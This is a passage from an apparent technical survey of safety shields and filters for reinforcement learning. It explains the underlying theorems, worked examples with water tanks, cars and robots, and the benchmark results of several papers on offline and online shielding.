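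$$W_{k+1}=\{\,g\in W_k:\ \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_k\,\}.$$

Here $g$ is a state of the game and $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows. Suppose the valve has just opened. With one second left before it may close, a level of 98 litres is too high, because 2 more litres would bring it to 100. With two seconds left, 96 litres is too high, because the level could reach 98 a second later. With three seconds left, 94 litres is too high. The removals stop when a pass removes nothing, and the remaining states form the winning region $W$, which is the invariant safe set of the finite model.

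The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in $W$:

$$\text{allowed}(g,l)=\{\,a:\ \delta(g,l,a)\in W\,\}.$$

The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. It keeps the valve open while the tank holds less than 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time.

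Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such shields are correct and minimally interfering. Correctness means that every reachable state has at least one allowed action and that no sequence of allowed actions breaks a rule. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation whatever the controller did next.

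Both proofs assume that the abstraction is correct. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 3 litres a second, the tank no longer fits the abstraction. In the game, any such departure is a win for the system player, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. In the tank example, all the states that follow a departure merge into one that the paper calls a paradise state, where every action is allowed. The shield would therefore stop restricting the controller once the tank behaved in a way the abstraction rules out.

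### Possible transitions without their probabilities

The abstraction doesn't need to say how likely each flow is. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, make this precise. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the real transition probabilities and $\mathcal{P}'$ those in the model. A shield that keeps the system out of bad states in the model also does so in reality if

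$$\mathcal{P}(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{P}'(s'\mid s,a)>0.$$

The model must therefore contain every transition that can happen, but its probabilities can be wrong. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious without making it unsafe. This is much weaker than requiring an accurate simulator, but it can still be hard to satisfy. For a drug, it would mean listing every effect that a dose could have in every kind of patient, including effects too rare to appear in the records used to compile the list.

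Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid-based tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings. Their shields keep track of every state the system could be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks for a learner that trained for 5,000 episodes. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Use of the shield | During training | After training |
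| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Policies trained with a shield still broke the rules after the shield was removed. The guarantee covers the policy and the shield together, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

A shield can also be added after training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that post-shielding works when the policy is already fixed, and that the policy needs no information about the shield. Post-shielding therefore suits a policy trained offline.

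### The perfect filter

A finite model suits a water tank measured in whole litres, but speeds and distances vary continuously. Oh and colleagues define their filter directly on such states. They describe the failure set with a margin function $g$ that is negative wherever the system has failed:

$$\mathcal{F}=\{s: g(s)<0\}.$$

For a car approaching a wall, $g$ could be the distance to the wall. The set $\Omega^*$ is the largest invariant safe set outside $\mathcal{F}$. In each of its states, the safe actions are those that cannot lead out of it:

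$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\ \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

A perfect filter $\phi$ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to carry out. It must satisfy two conditions for every state $s$ in $\Omega^*$:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposed action $a$.
- $\phi(s,a)=a$ whenever $a$ is already in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

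A more permissive filter would give up the guarantee. Oh and colleagues show that outside $\Omega^*$, every fixed policy has some chance of eventually failing. If a policy were certain to stay safe from a state outside $\Omega^*$, the states it could reach from there could be added to $\Omega^*$, but $\Omega^*$ is already the largest such set.

Their theorem makes three claims about a system with a perfect filter:

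1. **Safety.** The system never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever policy proposes the actions.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges when the filter is part of the environment.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

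The safety claim follows by induction. The system starts in $\Omega^*$. Suppose its state $s_t$ at step $t$ is in $\Omega^*$ and the policy proposes some action $a_t$. The filter carries out $\phi(s_t,a_t)$, which is in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ by the first condition, so every possible next state is also in $\Omega^*$. The system therefore never leaves $\Omega^*$, which contains no failure states.

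The proof uses nothing about $a_t$ except that it is an action, so the claim holds even for a badly trained offline policy. The proof also doesn't use the second condition or the fact that $\Omega^*$ is the largest set of its kind, so a filter that often blocks harmless actions is just as safe.

The optimality claim needs more, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Safety | Optimality |
| --- | --- | --- |
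| The system starts in the safe set | Needed | Needed |
| The model contains every transition that can happen | Needed | Needed |
| The failure set contains every hazard | Needed | Needed |
| The filter never lets an unsafe action through | Needed | Needed |
| The filter never blocks a safe action | | Needed |
| The policy is close to the best one in the filtered environment | | Needed |

### A car approaching a wall

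Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 12 m from a wall. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the policy chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. A car with speed $v$ and braking power $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so the largest invariant safe set consists of all states in which

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}\le d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The car starts in this set, since it needs 10 m and has 12 m. The filter works out where each action would leave the car 0.1 seconds later and checks the rule there.

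| Proposed action | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 10.5 m/s | 10.975 m | 11.025 m | Blocks |
| Coast | 10 m/s | 11 m | 10 m | Allows |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.5 m/s | 11.025 m | 9.025 m | Allows |

Accelerating would leave the car 5 cm short of the distance it needs to stop, so no later action could prevent a crash. Full braking is always available as a fallback, because it reduces the distance left and the distance needed by the same amount (0.975 m in the first 0.1 seconds). A car that satisfies the rule now will still satisfy it after braking.

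Now suppose the brakes are worn and give only 4 m/s², but the filter is still set to 5. It allows the car to coast for 0.1 seconds. If the car then brakes fully over the remaining 11 m, it hits the wall at $\sqrt{10^2-2\cdot4\cdot11}$, or about 3.5 m/s. The filter would even allow a second step of coasting, because the remaining distance would equal the 10 m stopping distance it calculates. The impact speed would then be about 4.5 m/s.

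The worn brakes also break the assumption of a safe start. At 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop and has only 12 m, so it would hit the wall at 2 m/s even if it braked immediately. Because the model's braking value is wrong, the filter treats this starting state as safe when it is outside the true safe set. A better policy could have reduced the damage by braking at once, but the filter did not require it to.

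Engineers can guard against worn brakes by designing the filter for the weakest brakes they consider possible. A filter designed for a deceleration of 4 m/s² would still be safe if the brakes delivered 5 m/s², though the car would slow down earlier than necessary. The filter would not protect against a hazard missing from the failure set, such as a cyclist in front of the wall.

### Whether filters cost performance

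Oh and colleagues set out to answer two common complaints about filters. The first is that enforcing hard limits during training interferes with learning and lowers the performance a policy can eventually reach. The second is that if a policy doesn't account for the filter, it may keep proposing the same unsafe action, and the overrides can make the system switch back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's.

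Their reply is the optimality claim. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe action available. Choosing the best action in the filtered environment therefore amounts to choosing the best safe action in the original one. For any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}.$$

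On the left, $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. Since the two sides agree at every state in $\Omega^*$, the two problems have the same best achievable return. A policy trained in the filtered environment is also overridden during training, so it can learn to avoid overrides that reduce its reward.

This answers the first complaint for a perfect filter if the comparison is with the best safe policy, though an unsafe policy may still earn more reward. It answers the second complaint only for policies trained with the filter in place, and offline policies usually are not. Their training data come from a behaviour policy that had no filter, and no filter overrides their actions before deployment.

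Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor for a reward of 10 or a longer route for a reward of 8. The corridor carries a small risk of hitting someone, which the reward doesn't account for. A policy trained offline on the robot's records learns to take the corridor. At deployment, a safety filter stops the robot at the entrance. If the policy responds only to the current state, and that state hasn't changed, it proposes the corridor again, so the robot stands there indefinitely and earns nothing. The robot is perfectly safe, but a policy trained with the same filter in place would have learned to take the longer route and earn 8.

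Engineers who have the filter before offline training begins can reduce this problem by restricting the maximum in the critic's update to safe actions, using $\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')$. Training then targets the best safe policy, but the critic must still extrapolate the values of safe actions that rarely appear in the dataset. The convergence claim also still depends on the learning algorithm's usual conditions, including sufficient coverage of states and actions, which a fixed dataset may not provide.

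### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the first, the car must reach a goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the second, it must drive quickly along a circle without crossing a wall.

They couldn't compute a perfect filter for either task because the exact method doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations have 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second. Instead, they used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a cautious fallback policy and a safety value function, which estimates whether a state is still recoverable. They built two filters from these.

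The value-based filter overrides the policy when the learned value function's estimate falls below a threshold, so it depends on training. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. The fallback policy was also learned, but the simulation checks whether it works in each case, so a poor fallback makes the filter block more actions than necessary without making it unsafe.

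The comparison included constrained policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose episodes ended when a violation occurred. Each method had five training runs on each task.

| | Violations during training | Final return, first task | Final return, circle task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout-based filter | None | About the same as without a filter | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About the same as without a filter | Below the rollout-based filter |
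| Soft actor-critic, no filter | Many | Similar to both filters | Below the rollout-based filter |
| Constrained policy optimisation, no filter | Many | Similar, after much longer training | Below the rollout-based filter, even after longer training |

The rollout-based filter also sped up learning on the circle task, where high rewards require high speed near a wall. The filter prevented crashes that would otherwise have ended many training episodes.

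These results support the safety claim in a favourable setting. The rollout-based filter checks actions in the same simulator that then carries them out, so its model has no errors. The violation counts also exclude the filter's training, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks.

The results are weaker evidence about optimality, since neither filter is perfect and nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. Every filtered policy had also trained with its filter, so the experiments don't show how much return an offline policy would lose if engineers added a filter only at deployment.

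### Adding a filter after training

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this directly on robots, though with policies that had learned online. Two four-legged robots play a game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. In the asymmetric version, an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

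Wu and colleagues learned the filter in this study by training a fallback policy and a safety critic against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. At each step, the filter searches for an action that the critic rates as safe and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the search fails, the filter uses the fallback policy.

They first trained policies with four standard methods and no filter, then measured how the same policies performed with the filter added. The table gives the results for the asymmetric game, averaged over five training runs. The safe rate is the percentage of games in which the robot committed no violation.

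| Training method | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filter added | Safe rate, no filter | Safe rate, filter added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode ends on a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 22.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 71.4 |

Three of the four methods won fewer games with the filter, even though a violation means an immediate loss. The method that had won most often dropped 22 percentage points in win rate and became no safer. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to policies that had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing unsafe actions. This is the second complaint about filters, and it also applies to offline policies.

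How much the filter reduced win rates depended on the version of the game. In a symmetric version, where both robots try to reach the other's line, adding the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 points and raised every method's safe rate, by up to 22.4 points. Policies trained with the filter from the start did best in both versions, winning about 77% of their games.

Those policies still committed a violation in 10% to 12% of games. Wu and colleagues prove that training with perfect filters can produce a policy that no opponent who also plays safely can exploit. Their learned filter is not perfect, and they leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question. In trials with a real robot and a human opponent, their method avoided violations in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender.

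### Gaussian-process shielding for unknown dynamics

A learned filter can still have a probability guarantee if its model reliably estimates its own uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) develops such a filter for systems whose dynamics are not known in advance. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. The margin is small near the training data and grows with distance from them.

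Their method doesn't learn everything from scratch. Engineers must supply a simple backup controller and an invariant safe set in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The shield then checks each action proposed by the policy:

1. It predicts the effect of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup controller, for $N$ steps in total.
2. For each step, it draws an ellipsoid around the predicted state that should contain the true state with high probability.
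3. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies within the invariant safe set. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The policy may therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup controller can probably bring the system back. If each check has a probability of at most $\epsilon_t$ of being wrong, then over $T$ steps

$$\Pr[\text{no violation}]\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t.$$

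If $\epsilon_t=0.0001$ at each of 1,000 steps, the sum is about 0.1, so at least 90% of episodes should have no violations. Like the theorem for perfect filters, this bound holds for any policy.

The guarantee depends on how well the Gaussian process has learned the dynamics. The theorem assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its errors stay within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty. This holds only with probability $1-\delta$, and a badly calibrated model may be wrong in every episode. The theorem also assumes that the predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution closely enough for the ellipsoids to be accurate.

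The ellipsoids may be too small even then. The published algorithm sizes them using the normal distribution for a single variable, although the state has several. With four state variables, an ellipsoid meant to miss the true state 1 time in 100,000 would miss it about 1 time in 900. A miss isn't necessarily a violation, but the stated bound relies on the 1 in 100,000 rate.

In tests on ten simulated tasks, the shield prevented all violations by the end of training, though some occurred earlier, before the model was calibrated. On one obstacle course, the shielded policy earned a return of 22.9, while a method that penalised violations during training earned 34.2 but was never safe. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the shielded policy had the highest return and a perfect safety record.

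Goodall and Belardinelli collected new data throughout training, which improved the model in the states the policy visited. With a fixed dataset, the model's predictions would stay uncertain wherever data is sparse. The shield would tend to hand control to the backup controller in those states, if the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate.

A weak backup controller can also make the learned policy irrelevant. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for staying upright and for moving forward, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The robot never fell and scored 1,000, the maximum for staying upright.

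## A shield computed from the training dataset

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield became more accurate because training kept producing new data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) instead computes a shield from a fixed dataset. Earlier probabilistic shields, such as the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), took their transition probabilities from a known model. The new method estimates them from the dataset, and it works for problems with finitely many states, where a program can count how often each action led to each next state.

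### From counts to probability intervals

Suppose the records show a robot taking the same action in the same state 100 times, and it fell into a trap 5 times. The observed frequency is 5%, but the true probability could be higher. Galesloot and colleagues put an interval around each estimate, with a half-width from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an observed frequency may lie from the true probability:

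$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},\qquad \delta_T=\frac{\delta}{\text{number of possible transitions}}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the dataset contains action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that at least one interval in the model misses the true value. Dividing $\delta$ among the transitions keeps this probability at or below $\delta$.

Take a problem with 50 states, 4 actions in each state and 4 possible next states for each action. It has $50\times4\times4=800$ transitions. With a total error of 0.1, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.000125. After 100 samples of a state-action pair, the half-width is

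$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16{,}000)}{200}}\approx0.22.$$

The interval's half-width is about 0.022 after 10,000 samples, and it shrinks by a factor of 10 for every 100-fold increase in data. With fewer than 5 samples, the half-width exceeds 1, so the data don't narrow down the probability.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model that gives a range for each transition probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of the environment's true transition probabilities lie within their ranges.

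The method also needs a list of which transitions are possible. Without one, engineers would have to treat every state as a possible outcome of every action. This would increase the number of transitions in the example from 800 to 10,000, but the half-width after 100 samples would rise only slightly, to about 0.25. An action that led to the same safe state in all 100 samples could then still have about a 25% chance of leading to a trap, which the list would rule out if it contained no such transition.

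### Scoring each action by its worst case

Engineers label some states as unsafe and others as targets. The requirement is to reach a target without entering an unsafe state first. Target states get a safety value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0. For every other state,

$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\min_{T\in\text{intervals}}\ \sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The minimum assigns as much probability to the worst next states as the intervals allow. The maximum represents choosing the safest action from then on. $Q(s,a)$ is therefore a worst-case estimate of the probability of meeting the requirement after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

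The shield allows an action if its safety value is greater than $1-\theta$, where the threshold $\theta$ is the accepted probability of failure. Suppose the robot's action leads to the trap in 5% of the records, and its other three outcomes are harmless. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield allows the action if its safety value is above 0.8.

| Samples | Half-width | Highest plausible chance of the trap | Safety value | Shield |
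| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.220 | 27% | 0.73 | Blocks |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 12% | 0.88 | Allows |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 7% | 0.93 | Allows |

The observed risk is the same in all three rows, so the shield blocks the action in the first row only because there are too few samples. If a fall is possible, the action would need more than 120 samples to pass, even with no recorded falls. An action that cannot lead anywhere dangerous can pass with no samples.

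The shield's penalty for missing data follows from a formula and a count, whereas CPQ raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions using a neural network whose errors nobody can bound in practice.

### The theorem and its inputs

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true probability of meeting the requirement if the system takes $a$ in $s$ and then always chooses the safest action. Galesloot and colleagues prove that for the actions on the shield's list,

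$$\Pr\big[\,Q^*(s,a)\ge1-\theta\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

If the true environment lies within the intervals, an action's true value is at least as good as its worst-case value over the intervals. An action that passes the shield's check on its worst-case value therefore also passes on its true value.

With $\theta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the 20% is a risk within an episode, and the 10% is the chance that the dataset was misleading. If the dataset was misleading, the shield may allow the same dangerous action in every episode.

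Like the theorem for perfect filters, this one covers any policy, provided that the policy picks from the list. It needs three inputs besides the data:

- **Labelled unsafe states.** The shield ignores any hazard that the labels leave out.
- **Known possible transitions.** A missing transition gets a probability of exactly 0, however often it happens in reality.
- **A safe enough action in every state.** At least one action in each state must pass the threshold.

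Carr and colleagues also require the second input for shields built from a model. The dataset removes the need to know the probabilities, but someone still has to know which outcomes are possible.

The proof also has a small gap when data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality applies to observed frequencies, but Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on smoothed estimates, which add a few imaginary observations of each possible outcome. In one benchmark, they add four of each. If there are four possible outcomes and 10 of 20 records show a fall into a trap, the observed frequency is 50% and the smoothed estimate is 39%. The difference is negligible with thousands of records, but with 20 the stated confidence does not strictly follow.

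### When no action is safe enough

In states with little data, every action may fail the threshold. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen. When it does in practice, Galesloot and colleagues find the action closest to the threshold and allow every action whose safety value is within a margin $\kappa$ of that action's value.

This workaround keeps the system running but doesn't enforce the threshold in those states. Suppose the best action has a safety value of 0.55 and $\kappa$ is 0.05. If the intervals are correct, each allowed action has at least a 50% chance of meeting the requirement, provided the system takes the safest actions afterwards. That guarantee is below the 80% threshold. If all the actions have safety values between 0 and 0.05, the workaround allows all of them, and the shield has no effect in that state.

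How often a shield falls back on this rule is therefore important. The offline paper doesn't report it, but a later paper that shares two of its authors does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) periodically recomputes a similar shield while a policy learns online. In most of its five simulated environments, the shield relied on the rule until its first update, after 1,000 episodes, and rarely needed it after one or two updates. The exception was when the shield used confidence intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, as in the offline paper. These sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to stop relying on the rule.

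In a fifth environment, where an aircraft must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the shield kept relying mostly on the workaround. The finished policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visited high-reward states more often, which narrowed the intervals for those states and made them look safer than alternatives with less data. The shield then kept the agent on a familiar route even if a safer one existed. These runs used a different kind of interval that has no statistical guarantee, so they don't contradict the theorem. But a fixed dataset could create the same bias towards whatever the behaviour policy did most often.

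### Safe policy improvement

Galesloot and colleagues use their shield together with safe policy improvement, a family of offline methods with a different idea of safety. Researchers in this area call the behaviour policy the baseline, $\pi_b$. Their aim is a new policy $\pi$ that performs at least about as well:

$$\Pr\big[\,J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-\zeta\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the loss they are willing to accept. "Safe" here refers only to expected reward. If the baseline is dangerous, a policy that is equally dangerous and earns slightly more counts as a safe improvement.

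The simplest approach is to estimate the environment from the observed frequencies and find the best policy for that estimate. This gives the guarantee if every state-action pair occurs often enough. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, state the required count as

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta},$$

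where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 50 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and an accepted loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, this comes to about 14 million samples of every pair.

Their method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), avoids having to sample every pair so often by changing the baseline only where the data are plentiful. If a state-action pair occurs no more than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. The method estimates the value of each action under the current policy, then in each state moves all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

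SPIBB has a theorem too, but the accepted loss $\zeta$ now depends on the chosen $N_\wedge$:

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{estimated improvement}.$$

Researchers usually choose $N_\wedge$ by what works in experiments. Galesloot and colleagues set it to 3 on three of their four benchmarks and 7 on the fourth. For the problem with 50 states, $N_\wedge = 3$ gives a $\zeta$ more than 400 times $V_{\max}$. No policy can lose more than twice $V_{\max}$, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this setting.

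A better proof can reduce the amount of data required. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) rewrites each action with many outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each. It does this only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it, though it remains far above 3 for any useful $\zeta$.

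SPIBB can still work well without a meaningful bound. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. Their improvement theorem doesn't cover this variant, but the variant had better worst-case results than the version the theorem covers.

### Shielding the baseline and the improvement step

SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, including any dangerous habits. Galesloot and colleagues therefore apply the shield in two places.

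The method first changes the baseline policy by setting the probability of each blocked action to zero and dividing its former probability equally among the allowed actions. It then restricts the improvement step so that probability can move only to actions that are both allowed and well sampled. All other actions keep their probabilities from the shielded baseline.

Suppose a robot at a junction can go in four directions, and $N_\wedge$ is 3. The dataset contains only 20 visits to the junction, so the intervals are nearly useless. The shield has to rely on the known transitions, which show that only going ahead can lead to a trap. The last four columns give the probability of each direction in percent.

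| Direction | Samples | Estimated value | Shield | Baseline | SPIBB | Shielded baseline | Shielded SPIBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead | 6 | 9 | Blocks | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 8 | 6 | Allows | 40 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | Allows | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Back | 2 | 8 | Allows | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Six lucky trips gave going ahead the highest estimated value, so SPIBB without the shield makes the robot go ahead 90% of the time. When the shield is added, the robot mostly goes left.

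The equal split also doubles the chance of going back, an action with only two samples. SPIBB copies the baseline because the data show how well the baseline performs, but nobody collected data with the shielded baseline. The performance claim therefore becomes that the new policy should do about as well as the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original one.

The same shield can work with other offline methods. Galesloot and colleagues also add it to DUIPI, which lowers the estimated value of an action when that estimate is uncertain. The shielded version assigns blocked actions a value of minus infinity, so the policy never learns to choose them.

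### Using the same list at decision time

The shield blocks actions during training. The finished policy is a table of action probabilities with zeros for the blocked actions, so it needs no further check as long as the software follows the table.

Engineers could also keep the list and use it as a runtime filter. At each step, the system would look up the allowed actions for the current state. Pre-shielding could use the list as it is. Post-shielding would also need a replacement for each blocked action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) choose the replacement from the safest actions available.

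This filter should never intervene on a policy from shielded SPIBB, so an intervention would indicate a software fault. The filter would be more useful for a policy trained another way, such as a neural network, because the theorem is about the list, regardless of how the policy was trained. However, a policy trained without the list may keep proposing blocked actions, which would bring back the performance problem from the previous section.

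A runtime filter can't improve a list computed from misleading data. Training and deployment would use the same wrong intervals, so applying the list at both stages would not provide two independent safeguards.

### Small risks that add up

With a threshold of 0.2, the shield checks in each state whether the requirement can still be met from there with a probability above 80%. It ignores the risks that the system took to reach that state, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 20% of episodes fail. Galesloot and colleagues say that they leave out past risk to keep the computation manageable.

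The following example is an illustration, not a result from their paper. A robot has to pass through ten rooms. In each room it can take a safe path or a shortcut with a 10% chance of falling into a trap. The dataset is large enough that the worst-case risk of each shortcut is still below 20%. After any shortcut, the robot could take safe paths for the rest of the way, so the shield counts only the risk of the current one and allows it. It does the same in the next room. A policy that takes every shortcut fails with probability

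$$1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%.$$

| Shortcuts taken | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Training a policy for reward favors taking all ten shortcuts if they save time. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the safest actions follow each choice.

The shield counts future risks that the robot can't avoid. One of Brorholt and colleagues' environments offers a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Once on a road, the agent has to follow it to the end. Their shield kept the agent off the risky road when it looked 100 steps ahead, but when it looked only 75 steps ahead, the agent took that road and was unsafe in 40% of episodes. The offline shield looks all the way to the target, so a short lookahead would not make it miss this kind of risk, but it does miss a series of optional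 risks.

Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield that instead keeps a running total of the extra risk taken and allows only the safest actions once further risk would push the total over the limit. In the example with ten rooms, it would allow two shortcuts and block the third.

But even this doesn't guarantee the limit when chance can lead to different situations. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to room A or room B, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot chooses the fatal action in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both will exceed the limit. If it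 blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that takes it only in that room and was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and permit every acceptable policy. They also construct shields that guarantee the limit by starting with only the safest actions and adding choices from a log file as long as the worst allowed policy stays within the limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) obtains a strict guarantee by adding information to the state. Both approaches require known transition probabilities, so neither applies directly to a fixed dataset.

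### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield on four simulated problems.

| Benchmark | States | Task | Threshold | Share of random actions in the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random MDPs | 50 or 100 | Reach a goal in a randomly generated environment with traps | 0.2 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over | 0.2 | 95% |
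| Frozen Lake | 64 | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 0.2 | 50% |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 0.01 | 50% |

The paper gives the size of Random MDPs as 100 states in the main description and 50 in the parameter tables and appendix. This hardly affects the intervals, since the half-width after 100 samples would be 0.23 with 100 states and 0.22 with 50. The inconsistency in the margin $\kappa$ for Wet Chicken, which is 0.05 in one table and 0.5 in another, could matter more. At 0.5, the workaround could allow an action 50 percentage points less safe than the best one.

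They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, each time generating a new dataset with the baseline, training a policy on it and evaluating that policy in the true environment. They report the average return over all runs and over the ten worst runs (the worst 1%). The second average measures performance when the dataset is unlucky, whereas Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes of a single policy.

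With small datasets, the shielded methods had higher average returns than the unshielded ones. With large datasets, the two mostly performed about equally well, so the shield did not prevent the methods from learning nearly optimal policies. The gains from shielding were generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. On Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

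The theorem can explain little of the Pacman result. The problem has about 470,000 state-action pairs, and with a threshold of 0.01, a move that could get the agent eaten immediately would need at least 80,000 samples to pass. The agent can often avoid such moves, but wherever no action passed, the shield had to use the workaround. Ranking actions by their worst case seems to help even when there is too little data for the guarantee to hold.

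The evidence about safety is indirect. In all four benchmarks, unsafe states have negative rewards and other states have rewards of zero or more. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the sign of the average return, since a negative average means the policy sometimes enters an unsafe state. The average return of the shielded methods stayed above zero on three benchmarks. On Random MDPs it started slightly below zero, and the researchers note that avoiding every trap may be impossible there.

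A positive return doesn't show that a policy is safe. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into a trap gives −1, a policy that falls in 30% of episodes and reaches the goal in the rest has an average undiscounted return of 0.4. This is a particular problem for Wet Chicken, where the boat receives more reward at each step the closer it is to the waterfall, which can outweigh some falls. The true environments were known, so the failure probabilities could have been computed directly, as Brorholt and colleagues later did for their own environments.

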